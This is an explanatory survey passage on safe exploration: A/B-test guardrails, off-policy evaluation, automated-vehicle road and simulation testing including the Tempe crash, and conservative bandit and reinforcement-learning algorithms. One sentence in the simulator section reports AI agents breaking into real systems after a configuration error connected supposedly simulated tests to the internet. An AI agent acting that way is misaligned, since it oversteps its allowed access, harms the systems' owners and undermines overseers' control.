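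Harm to users is hard to measure. Kohavi and Longbotham point out that a worse search engine makes people type more queries, which looks like growth in the short run. They prefer sessions per user, but this metric needs more users than most others to detect a change and, unlike the click rate, does not become more sensitive as a test runs longer.

*Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) sets a separate limit for advertisers. A new policy must retain at least 97% of the baseline's score on clicks plus ten times conversions (the purchases or sign-ups that the advertiser wants). Analysts check this on logged data before exposing any advertiser to the policy in a live test.

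### Mostly production, a little at random

A/B tests are slow and expensive. Bottou and colleagues note that each one requires a complete implementation of the change and typically takes a couple of months. Firms can use one randomised log to evaluate many policies, so they also collect data by adding some randomness to the production policy.

*Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (Zhu and Kveton, 2021) describes the usual way to collect data safely. If the logging policy must earn at least 95% of what the production policy earns, the firm sends 95% of its traffic to the production policy and spreads the other 5% evenly over all actions. As long as no reward is negative, this meets the limit even if the random actions earn nothing. If they earn half as much per visitor as the production policy, the loss is 2.5%.

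However, this mixture collects little data on actions that the production policy never takes. With 100 possible actions, each such action gets 0.05% of the traffic, or 500 views in a million. If the target policy always takes one of these actions, each of its 500 views has an importance weight of 2,000. Zhu and Kveton prove that this mixture is in general not the best use of the tolerance.

A bandit algorithm that shifts traffic towards the better options as results come in would show the worse ones to fewer people. But firms often prefer a logging policy that stays fixed for a period, because an adaptive algorithm must collect responses and update the traffic split almost in real time, which places heavy demands on their computing systems. Zhu and Kveton add that many adaptive algorithms explore heavily at the start, when a bad experience for users can lead the firm to end the experiment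 early.

Adaptive data are also harder to analyse. Suppose an offer sells half the time, and the algorithm shows it once, drops it after a failure and shows it once more after a success. The sales rate in the log is 0 half the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time. Its expected value is 0.375, below the true rate of 0.5, because the algorithm collects no more data after an initial failure.

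Even a staged rollout can mislead an analyst who pools the stages. Suppose 1% of visitors see the treatment on Friday, when 20% of all visitors buy, and 50% see it on an equally busy Saturday, when 10% buy. Both versions sell equally well on each day, but the pooled sales rates are 10% for the treatment and 17% for the control.

Tucker and Joachims (2022), in *Variance-Optimal Augmentation Logging for Counterfactual Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, give another reason to prefer infrequent updates. The firm can check each policy before anyone sees it, whereas constant adaptation leaves a system open to manipulation. Spotify's *Why We Use Separate Tech Stacks for Personalization and Experimentation* notes that a firm that uses a bandit to personalise its product still has to compare versions of that bandit in A/B tests.

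A fixed policy keeps showing a bad option until the period ends or somebody stops it, so the guardrails and the size of the random share matter more.

### Adding new data to an old log

Even a large log can't replace live collection if it lacks actions that the target policy would take. The shop's old records contain no coupons, so they cover only the target policy's decisions without coupons, which contribute 0.04 to its value. The other 80% of its decisions are coupons. Since each visitor makes at most one purchase, these could add anything from 0 to 0.8, and the policy's value lies between 0.04 and 0.84. Bottou and colleagues use bounds of this kind to separate uncertainty due to a small sample from uncertainty due to untried actions. More records of the same kind reduce the first but not the second, which remains until someone tries those actions.

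Tucker and Joachims therefore ask which new observations would add most to an existing log, and call the answer *augmentation logging*. They pool the old and new data and treat them as if a single mixed policy had collected everything. If *α* is the share of new data, the mixed policy takes action *a* with probability

(1 − *α*) × old probability + *α* × new probability.

The importance weights divide by this mixed probability, and the best new policy minimises the resulting variance. If there is enough new data, the mixed policy can match the best one-step policy from the previous section. With less new data, the new policy concentrates on the actions that the log lacks most.

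Suppose the shop has 900 old records, all with free delivery, and can collect 100 more. The best mixed policy would show the coupon 83% of the time, but even if all 100 new records use the coupon, they will make up only 10% of the total.

| What the 100 new visitors see | Coupon share in the pooled data | Variance per visitor | Expected unsubscribes among the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 5% | 3.77 | 3.5 |
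| Target policy | 8% | 2.33 | 5 |
| Coupon for everyone | 10% | 1.85 | 6 |

Showing everyone the coupon gives the most accurate estimate and loses the most subscribers. The design has no safety constraint.

Bad guesses about the rewards do not bias the estimate, because the design always keeps coverage. If the firm has no guesses, it can assume that the average squared reward is the same for all actions.

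Tucker and Joachims tested the method on records from Yahoo's front page, where the site had chosen articles at random. This let them simulate other policies by keeping only the visits in which the simulated choice matched the real one. They used visits with 19 available articles and randomly generated the old and target policies. Each trial combined 900 old observations with 100 new ones. Over a broad range of settings, their design had substantially lower variance than collecting the new data with the target policy or uniformly at random. The advantage vanished when the old policy was uniform or when the target policy had moved all the probability from the old policy's top article to the second. In the latter case, the target policy was nearly deterministic, so running it was already close to the best design.

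They also argue that augmentation improves users' experience, because it shifts the pooled data towards the target policy, which experimenters usually believe is better. The success rates at Microsoft and Spotify suggest this belief is wrong more often than not.

### Losses that an average hides

A limit on average loss suits much of this work because one badly chosen article loses the firm a click, the firm can switch back to the old version, and the total loss over millions of visits stays close to its expected value. For streaming services, Douglas and colleagues describe the aim as keeping the average streaming rate during data collection from falling much below that of the production policy.

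Small losses can add up across tests, though. Rydberg warns of changes that each lower an unwatched metric by 0.2%. Twenty such changes would lower it by nearly 4%, even if every test stayed within its own limit. Li and colleagues' loss budget covers all the stages of one release but not a series of releases.

Some harm does not appear in clicks or sales. Kohavi and Longbotham mention Facebook's experiment on emotional contagion, which many people considered unethical. They suggest asking whether the firm could make the change for all users without a test, and whether a newspaper report of the experiment would cause a public relations problem. A firm may catch some bad experiments this way, but the first answer depends on its own standards and the second on its reputation.

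An average can also hide a severe loss for a small group. Kohavi and Longbotham describe a script that works in most browsers but makes the site unusable in an old version of Internet Explorer. If 2% of visitors use that version and stop buying, total sales fall by 2%, which is within a 3% tolerance. If the same change raises sales by 3% among everyone else, total sales go up. The loss budget also lets gains for some treated users offset losses for others.

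Rydberg recommends a separate guardrail for each group of users to catch changes that help the average user but hurt a particular group. However, the firm has to identify the group beforehand, and estimates for a group with 2% of the traffic are about seven times less precise than estimates for all users. A limit strict enough to protect such a small group will therefore also stop many harmless tests.

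Group limits are even harder to enforce when users affect one another. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) considers a ride-hailing company that pays drivers extra to work in selected zones, which could leave other zones short of drivers. Before accepting a plan, the method subtracts two allowances from the estimated effect on the guardrail metric, one for sampling error and one for bias from such spillovers. An ordinary A/B test can miss spillovers completely. If the treatment crashes a server that both groups share, both groups suffer, and the difference between them may barely change.

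## Testing automated vehicles on roads and in simulation

A fatal crash is irreversible, unlike a bad web page, which a firm can withdraw within hours. Papers on constrained data collection therefore cite vehicle testing, alongside website experiments, as a reason for their work, although they do not test their methods on vehicles. Vehicle testers have mostly relied on other protections. They restrict what happens on public roads and simulate the most dangerous situations.

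The software that drives an automated vehicle is a policy. The state includes the positions and speeds of everything nearby, the actions are steering, braking and accelerating, and the obvious cost function assigns 1 to each crash.

### How many miles a road test needs

In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive before anyone could compare their death rate with that one.

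If the probability of a death in any one mile is *F*, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than *F*, testers need a distance at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*).

For the human death rate, this gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 vehicles, more than anyone was known to have in 2016, would need about 12.5 years to drive that far, running day and night at an average of 25 mph.

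That is the most favourable case. If deaths do occur, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√*x* of the estimated rate, where *x* is the number of deaths. A margin of 20% therefore requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human fatality rate.

| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
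| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The distances in the last row give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the vehicles were only 5% safer than human drivers, the distance needed to detect the improvement in deaths would rise to 215 billion miles.

A larger fleet finishes sooner, but it has to cover the same distance, with the same number of deaths. Human drivers would have killed about as many people over that distance, so the test does not necessarily make the roads more dangerous. Still, on-policy evaluation cannot measure the death rate this precisely until about 96 people have died. Kalra and Paddock point out that the comparison also changes over time, since the US death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, and that testers need many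 millions more miles to confirm that a software change has made a difference.

### The most informative manoeuvres

Importance weighting could reduce the test mileage if the car took risky actions more often. Suppose an automated car turning across oncoming traffic goes through a very short gap once in 10,000 turns, and 1 in 100 of those short-gap turns ends in a crash. In its other turns, the chance of a crash is 1 in 100 million. The short gaps then account for 99% of its crashes on these turns.

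The one-step rule makes each action's probability proportional to its target probability times the square root of its crash rate. The lowest-variance behaviour policy therefore takes the short gap in 9% of turns. It needs about 1/83 as many turns as on-policy evaluation for the same accuracy, but it crashes 900 times as often per turn, so it causes about eleven times as many crashes in total.

A crash during road testing could also involve oncoming drivers, who were not asked to take part. Website visitors often do not know that they are in an experiment, but they risk far less. On public roads, developers therefore usually run the policy they intend to deploy, with a trained operator ready to take over.

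### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a Volvo fitted with experimental driving software, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the final seconds before the crash.

According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. The classification then switched several times between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. The software discarded her earlier positions with each switch, so it failed to predict that she would enter the car's path.

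The software identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to avoid the collision even with the hardest braking that Uber allowed. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It had not designed the car to brake hard if braking could only reduce the force of a crash, not prevent it. After the delay, the car sounded an alert and began to slow down gently, and it hit the woman at 39 mph.

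An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and react. The operator was watching a television programme on her phone and looked up about one second before the crash. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed contributing factors including Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

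The operator's behaviour was extreme, but the NTSB also treated it as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people monitor an automated system less closely than they should. Uber had done little to counter this. It had reduced the crew from two operators to one and rarely reviewed recordings from the operator-facing camera. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking to avoid radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggest that this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

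Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Even with no deaths on those trips, the formula above would show only that the chance of a death was below about 1 in 17,000 per trip. Such a record is weak evidence that the software is safe, but it gives an operator little reason to keep watching the road.

The crash also happened within the limits Uber had set for its tests. The car was on a mapped route, on a dry road, and travelling no faster than the permitted 45 mph. It was running the policy that Uber wanted to evaluate, not trying a risky manoeuvre to learn from it, so a rule that the behaviour policy must be no more dangerous than the target policy would have made no difference.

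Safety drivers also complicate the statistics. When one takes over, the log doesn't record what the software would have done next, so developers have to reconstruct the event and estimate whether the vehicle would have crashed.

### Current rules for road tests

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that states require developers to submit a plan for managing crash risk and operator inattention before permitting a test. It also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, to require developers to submit safety assessments, which had been voluntary.

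California adopted new rules for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026. A background paper for a hearing of the California State Assembly (2026) describes them as the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing in 2018. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test its vehicles with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to operate commercially. Each phase requires 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles. The manufacturer must also prepare a *safety case*, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

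The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can restrict a fleet's size, location and speed, and the weather it drives in. In an emergency, local officials can close an area electronically, and manufacturers must direct their vehicles out of it within two minutes. Some of these provisions take effect later than others. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that robotaxi companies must also meet requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

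Driving the required 50,000 miles can expose serious faults, but it is far too short a test to establish a crash rate. At the human rate of reported crashes, a vehicle would have about 0.1 crashes in that distance. A vehicle that crashed ten times as often would still have a 39% chance of finishing without a crash. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the safety case.

Federal rules also require companies to report crashes. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers prototypes and finished vehicles, with or without a safety operator. Companies must report a crash within five days if the automated system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it and the crash had serious consequences, such as a death, a trip to hospital, a deployed air bag or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. Less serious crashes of automated vehicles go into monthly reports,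 generally if the damage exceeds $1,000. Companies that fail to report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

The 2025 order relaxed some requirements. FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) notes that companies previously had one day to report a death. The records also contain errors. NHTSA says that companies confused fully automated systems with driver-assistance systems in earlier reports. Calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles driven, which California's new rules require companies to report.

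These reports help regulators find defects, but only after a crash. Regulators can also investigate individual cases. After a Waymo vehicle hit a student pedestrian, who reported minor injuries, the NTSB began an investigation and NHTSA opened its own evaluation on 28 January 2026.

The requirements described here limit where and when a vehicle drives and who supervises it, much as some learning algorithms forbid a policy from entering certain states. None of the requirements caps the expected harm of a test.

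### Making the surrounding traffic more dangerous

*A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) still describes real critical events as rare and expensive to collect. In a simulator, engineers can produce them cheaply and without injuring anyone. But if they fill the simulator with reckless drivers, the tested car will crash far more often than it would on a real road, so the crash count alone will not give the real-world crash rate.

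*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) uses importance weighting to estimate a tested car's crash rate in natural traffic. The method changes the behaviour of the surrounding cars and leaves the tested car's policy unchanged. Natural traffic corresponds to the target policy, more adversarial traffic to the behaviour policy, and the tested car is part of the environment.

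They first simulated natural traffic using highway recordings from two University of Michigan projects. For each type of situation, such as following another car at a given distance and speed, they counted how often drivers chose each of 33 manoeuvres: 31 levels of braking or acceleration and a lane change to either side. Once a second, each simulated car chooses a manoeuvre at random, using the frequencies for its current situation as probabilities.

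The program then assigns a *criticality* to each manoeuvre that a nearby car could make. This is the manoeuvre's natural probability multiplied by the chance that it leads to a crash with the tested car. The chance of a crash depends on the tested car's software, which Feng and colleagues treated as unknown, so they estimated that chance with standard models of driving behaviour.

At each moment, only the car with the highest total criticality may depart from natural behaviour. It still drives naturally with probability ε, and otherwise it chooses each manoeuvre with probability proportional to that manoeuvre's criticality.

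Suppose this car would naturally cut in front of the tested car once in 1,000 such moments, and 10% of those cut-ins cause a crash. It would brake hard once in 100 moments, and 1% of those cases cause a crash. Its other manoeuvres are harmless. Both dangerous manoeuvres have a criticality of 0.0001, so if ε is 0.5, the adjusted probabilities are

cut-in: 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2505

hard braking: 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.255.

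A crash after a cut-in then counts as 0.001 / 0.2505 = 0.004 crashes, and a crash after hard braking counts as 0.01 / 0.255 = 0.039. The crash rate per moment rises from 0.0002 to 0.0276, while the weighted average remains 0.0002. Reaching the same accuracy takes about 1/47 as many runs.

Natural driving keeps a share of ε, so every manoeuvre that occurs in natural traffic remains possible and coverage holds. This share also limits each weight to at most 1/ε, which is 2 in this example. If the models are wrong about the tested car, the estimate remains unbiased but requires more runs.

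The weights of successive moments multiply, as they do for the shop's sequence of ten offers. If every car deviated at every step, the variance would grow exponentially, which is why earlier methods of this kind handled only a few cars for a few seconds. Feng and colleagues let only one car deviate at a time, and the others keep a weight of 1. In their experiments, they altered fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres near the tested car.

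They tested two simulated cars over stretches of 400 metres, one with a conventional driving model and one with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. They stopped when the estimated crash rate was accurate to within 30% at 90% confidence. The first car needed about 500 times fewer tests than in natural traffic, and the second about 6,000 times fewer. The 6,000-fold figure comes from a run that needed 23,200 tests. In repeated runs, the second car needed an average of between 2,270 and 9,400 tests, depending on ε.

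### Training the traffic

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) replaced the fixed ε with a neural network that sets the probability of an adversarial manoeuvre based on the positions and speeds of the cars.

The network's training reward is zero if the run ends without a crash. After a crash, the reward is minus the product of two importance weights, one for the traffic policy that the network is learning and one for the policy that generated the run. Averaged over many runs, this product equals the average squared weighted outcome, which the one-step rule minimises. A higher reward therefore means a lower variance.

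Crashes are so rare that ordinary training fails, because most time steps in driving data contain no danger and only add noise to the signal from the few that do. Feng and colleagues removed the harmless steps from the training data and joined the critical ones. In a preliminary exercise, where the network only had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the steps. The network then learned the task, whereas one trained on all the steps did not.

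The choice of behaviour policy also mattered during training. When the network being trained controlled the traffic that generated its training data, the finished test environment underestimated the crash rate. Keeping the traffic policy fixed avoided the problem.

Feng and colleagues then tested a real Lincoln MKZ, running the open-source driving software Autoware, on a highway track and an urban track. The surrounding traffic existed only in a simulator, which synchronised the virtual cars with the real one, and the real car steered and braked in response to them.

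| Test | Tests needed in natural traffic | Tests needed in adversarial traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021: conventional simulated car, 400 m | 43.9 million | 87,400 | about 500 times |
| 2021: trained simulated car, 400 m | 141 million | 23,200 | about 6,000 times |
| 2023: simulated car, two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | about 2,100 times |
| 2023: simulated car, three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | about 940 times |
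| 2023: simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | about 2,400 times |
| 2023: real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
| 2023: real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

The track results are the most striking, because a team can drive a real car 156 times but not 25 million times. This also means that nobody could check the track estimate against the full set of natural tests. Feng and colleagues did make that comparison on the simulated two-lane highway, using 234 million natural runs, and the weighted crash rates agreed with the natural ones within the precision of the test.

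### What the simulator leaves out

"Unbiased" in these results means that adversarial traffic gives the same average crash rate as the *simulated* natural traffic. If the simulation is wrong, the estimate approaches the wrong rate. In the example above, if real drivers cut in twice as often as the recorded ones, the true crash rate is 0.0003, but the estimate still approaches 0.0002 as more runs are added.

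A manoeuvre that never appears in the recordings is a harder problem. Based on the recordings, its natural probability is zero, so its criticality is also zero and the simulator never runs it. The shop's old records had the same coverage failure, but here it is less visible because the simulator still produces a crash rate that appears to cover every manoeuvre.

The 2021 recordings were made on dry highways in daylight. The simulation contained only vehicles and did not test whether the car could correctly perceive them. In Tempe, the software failed to classify a pedestrian at night, so the simulation could not have reproduced any of the main elements of that crash. The 2023 version added more kinds of road but still focused on road geometry and the movement of other vehicles. Feng and colleagues suggest that engineers could add conditions such as weather if they had enough data on them.

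Simulation also protects people only if nothing in the test can affect the outside world. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the AI company Anthropic reported that a configuration error connected supposedly simulated tests to the internet, and that its AI agents broke into real systems.

### Average limits and irreversible harm

There is a case for limiting average cost in road tests, because regulators already measure road safety as deaths per mile, and a rule that allowed no chance of a crash would forbid driving altogether. Strict limits can also lead to more deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues that automated vehicles in widespread use would cover more miles and become safer sooner.

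A developer can't tell from a test programme whether it is meeting such a limit. Suppose it may exceed the human death rate by 10% during a million miles of testing. The limit is then 0.012 expected deaths, compared with 0.011 for human drivers. A car ten times as dangerous as a human driver would still have a 90% chance of finishing the million miles without a death, so the developer would usually see no sign of a violation, and the first sign would be a death. The formal constraint on cost-value proposed in 2024 also limits an average, so it would have the same weakness if the cost were a fatal crash.

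Developers can instead limit events that happen often enough to count, such as near misses or hard braking. California's new rules require reports of hard braking. But these measures can mislead. Uber used its one-second delay to prevent unnecessary hard braking, so a limit on hard braking would have favoured a design that delayed braking in a real emergency.

An average limit is therefore reasonable for frequent minor damage, but for deaths it should be combined with safeguards that work in each emergency. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second operator back in the car, monitored the operators' attention in real time, and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

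## Learning without falling behind a known policy, 2012 to 2026

Regulators compare automated vehicles with human drivers because it is hard to say how many deaths would be acceptable. A firm with a working website can similarly compare alternatives with its baseline policy. Its managers may not know how many lost sales they can afford, but they can usually state a tolerance, the share by which sales may fall while an algorithm tries alternatives. The algorithms below use this tolerance while they look for a better policy, first in bandits and later in problems with several steps. Mukherjee and colleagues use a similar limit while evaluating a policy.

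### Earning room to explore

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a fictional company that wants to test new landing pages but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. The heavy early exploration of an ordinary bandit algorithm could break this limit within days, even if the algorithm made up the loss later. They therefore apply the constraint after every round *t*:

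total expected reward of the first *t* actions ≥ (1 − tolerance) × *t* × the baseline's expected reward per round.

The left side minus the right side is the safety budget. In the shop, 20% of visitors who see free delivery buy something, so a tolerance of 10% sets the minimum at 0.18 sales per visitor. Each visitor who sees free delivery adds 0.02 to the budget. An untested coupon might produce no sales, so each visitor who sees it could subtract 0.18. It therefore takes nine visitors with free delivery to offset one with the coupon. At this stage the shop explores no faster than if it sent a fixed 90% of its traffic to the baseline.

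Exploration speeds up as data arrive. Conservative UCB builds on the standard *upper confidence bound* method, which always tries the option with the highest plausible reward. Before each trial, Conservative UCB calculates what the budget would be if every alternative's true reward were at the lower end of its confidence interval. The trial goes ahead if the result is not negative, and otherwise the visitor sees the baseline. The calculation also applies the latest lower end to all earlier trials, so a better estimate restores some of the budget those trials used.

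Suppose the coupon sells steadily at 30%. With the simplest interval in the paper and a 5% chance of error, the margin around that estimate after *s* coupon viewers is

√(2 × ln(*s*³ / 0.05) / *s*).

After 1,000 coupon viewers the margin is 0.218, so the lower end is 0.082 and the trials have used 1,000 × (0.18 − 0.082) = 98 sales of budget. By then about 4,900 visitors must have seen free delivery to cover this. The figure hardly rises after that, because the interval soon shrinks fast enough for further coupon viewers to restore the budget, and the shop can stop showing free delivery. A tolerance of 5% would raise the 4,900 to about 10,900. (The interval allows for noisier rewards than sales, so a tighter one would shorten this phase.)

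### What the constraint costs

The usual measure of a learning algorithm's losses is its *regret*, the total expected reward it gives up compared with always choosing the best option. With *K* alternatives and *n* rounds, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret of Conservative UCB is at most of the order of

√(*Kn*) + *K* / (tolerance × the baseline's reward per round).

The first term also applies to an ordinary algorithm. The constraint adds the second term, which hardly grows with the number of rounds and so becomes a small share of the total over a long run.

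A simpler method, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, runs only the baseline until the budget can cover the worst losses of an ordinary algorithm, then switches to that algorithm. In the worst case, it multiplies the regret by about 1 / (tolerance × the baseline's reward), which is 50 for the shop. A firm that plans for four times as many visitors also has to wait about twice as long before it tries anything new.

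Wu and colleagues prove that the added term is unavoidable in the worst case, up to a logarithmic factor, even if the limit applies only at the end of the run. The term can be small if the baseline is nearly the best option and most alternatives are clearly worse, because the algorithm drops the bad ones quickly and loses little whenever it returns to the baseline. In their simulations, the baseline's average reward was 0.5, one alternative's was 0.6 and the other three had 0.4. With a 10% tolerance, Conservative UCB eventually did almost as well as the unconstrained algorithm, and having to learn the baseline's reward made little difference.

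Later work changed what the firm observes or how it states the limit. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) applies the constraint to rewards that depend on the features of each situation. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) covers users who only report which of two items they prefer. Applying the earlier algorithm directly to that problem can produce regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With the paper's two new algorithms, the constraint again only adds a term to the regret.

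A percentage tolerance also permits larger total losses the longer the test runs. At 10%, the shop could lose 20,000 sales over a million visitors. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) instead caps the total expected loss relative to the baseline at an amount that grows logarithmically with the number of rounds.

### Why nobody can guarantee actual sales

These limits apply to expected rewards. Managers might prefer a guarantee that, at every moment, actual sales so far are at least 90% of what the baseline would actually have sold. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that no algorithm can guarantee this, because even the best policy can sell less by chance.

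Suppose the shop already knows that the coupon is better and shows it to the first visitor. The coupon has a 70% chance of producing no sale, and free delivery would have had a 20% chance of producing one. If the two outcomes are independent, the shop has a 14% chance of breaking the promise with its first visitor. An allowance for bad luck would have to grow with the square root of the number of steps, which would steadily weaken the promise in absolute terms.

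The problem disappears if the baseline gives a fixed, known reward. The algorithm can then accumulate rewards and explore only when its total would stay above the minimum even if the next reward were zero. Wu and colleagues give a method of this kind that works even if an adversary chooses the other rewards, though the added regret in their bound is then roughly squared. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) also assumes a constant baseline reward and suggests health care and investment as uses. A savings account fits that assumption, but the outcome of a standard medical treatment usually varies from patient to patient.

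### When returning to the baseline does not help

In a bandit, the algorithm's earlier actions do not affect the baseline's expected reward, but in a problem with several steps they can. If customers have learned from a week of coupons to wait for the next one, free delivery may sell to only 15% of visitors the week after. The supposedly safe policy then falls 0.03 sales per visitor short of the 0.18 minimum, instead of exceeding it by 0.02.

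Garcelon and colleagues therefore applied the constraint to the sequence of policies that the algorithm has actually chosen. The expected total reward from running that sequence again from the start must be at least the required share of what the baseline would earn over the same time. This removes luck in the rewards but keeps the effect of one policy on the next. They rejected using each policy's long-run average reward because it is a poor guide if the policy runs only briefly. Averaging over everything the algorithm might have done is fairer, but nobody can estimate that average accurately from one run.

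To check the condition, the algorithm first builds a set of plausible models of the environment from all its data, including data from the baseline. It picks the policy that looks best under the most favourable model, then adds up pessimistic estimates for that policy and all earlier ones. If the total is too low, it runs the baseline instead.

Regret grows with the square root of the number of steps, as it does without the constraint. But the algorithm may have to return to the baseline more often than in a bandit. In a process that never resets, the bound on the number of baseline steps also grows with the square root of the total number of steps. Restarting the process after every episode makes the bound logarithmic.

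The test problem was a warehouse that holds up to six items and faces random demand. The baseline earned 0.565 per step on average and the best policy 0.603. Over 100 runs, the constrained algorithm met the condition at every tolerance tested, while the unconstrained one often violated it in the first 15,000 of 70,000 steps.

The theory for processes without resets assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state from any other. This can hold for a warehouse, which can reorder when it runs out of stock, but not for a helicopter that might crash. The guarantee therefore does not cover irreversible damage, which engineers worry about most.

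Building a model is also impractical in large or continuous problems. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) replaces the model with importance weighting. Its algorithm estimates a new policy's value from episodes produced by earlier policies, capping the largest weights and subtracting a margin for error. This works only if the earlier policies cover the new one well enough.

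### One very bad episode

A limit on the running total of reward lets an algorithm perform very badly in some episodes if it did well enough in earlier ones. Suppose a robot's baseline policy has a value of 10 per episode, and the robot's expected total may fall at most 10% below the baseline's. After nine baseline episodes, the expected total is 90. The robot can then run a policy with a value of zero in the tenth episode, because 90 is 90% of the baseline's expected total of 100. After 900 baseline episodes, it can run that policy for 100 episodes in a row.

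*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) requires the expected reward to stay above a fixed minimum in every episode. The algorithm can therefore no longer use surplus reward from earlier episodes to make up for a worse one. The paper's example is a robot that should not damage itself while learning to walk.

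Their method, StepMix, follows the baseline for the first part of an episode and then switches to a more promising policy. For each possible switching point, it calculates a pessimistic value. Suppose the minimum is 9, and switching after six steps gives 9.6 while switching after five gives 8.4. These two plans differ only at the sixth step. At that step StepMix follows the promising policy with probability

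(9.6 − 9) / (9.6 − 8.4) = 0.5,

which brings the pessimistic value to exactly 9. As the estimates improve, the switch comes earlier, until the promising policy runs from the start.

The stricter limit again adds a term to the regret that hardly grows with the number of episodes. The term is larger when the baseline is far from the best policy or the permitted shortfall is small, and it grows up to fourfold each time the shortfall is halved. In simulations of tiny problems with five states, five actions and three steps, StepMix never broke the limit, while an unconstrained algorithm did so early on. StepMix works only with finite sets of states and actions.

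StepMix also needs a baseline. If the firm has only records from an unknown safe policy, it can first learn a baseline from them. Li, Huang and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if there are enough records. They tested this on the same small problem, using 5,000 and 8,000 recorded episodes.

A second version, EpsMix, chooses at random between the baseline and the promising new policy before each episode and follows that policy for the whole episode. The expected reward averaged over the draw meets the limit, but the chosen policy's expected reward may not. If the baseline's value is 10 and the pessimistic estimate for the new policy is zero, EpsMix can run the new policy in one episode out of ten, the same share of bad episodes as under the cumulative limit. A per-episode limit gives the robot real protection only if it applies to the policy that runs.

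Even then, the limit is on expected reward, so a policy can satisfy it and still have a small chance of destroying the robot. In bandits, *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) goes further by applying the limit to every round, but still to expected reward.

### A separate limit on cost

A baseline limit stops mattering once learning has succeeded, because the best policy earns at least as much as the baseline. A limit on a separate cost still applies after learning. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, the aim is to find the highest-value policy whose cost-value is at or below a fixed limit, and that policy may earn less than the best policy overall. Daoudi and colleagues distinguish the two by what they constrain: conservative exploration constrains the learning algorithm, while this formulation constrains the optimal policy.

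Even if an algorithm ends with such a policy, its guarantee may bound only the total excess cost during learning. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) cites a 2020 result in which this bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes. If the bound were 10 times the square root, the excess could reach 1,000 units after 10,000 episodes and 10,000 units after a million. The total would then grow tenfold even as the average per episode fell from 0.1 to 0.01.

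Zuo and Stradi study the stricter problem in which the expected cost must stay within the limit in every episode. The learner starts with a known safe policy and an upper bound on its cost. An existing algorithm, S-OPS, runs either this policy or a new one, and sets the probability so that the expected cost meets the limit. If the limit is 10, the safe policy costs at most 9.9 and the new one at most 12, the safe policy has to run with probability

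(12 − 10) / (12 − 9.9) = 95%.

If the safe policy's cost were only 5, the figure would be 2/7, or 29%. A safe policy with a wide margin therefore allows much more exploration.

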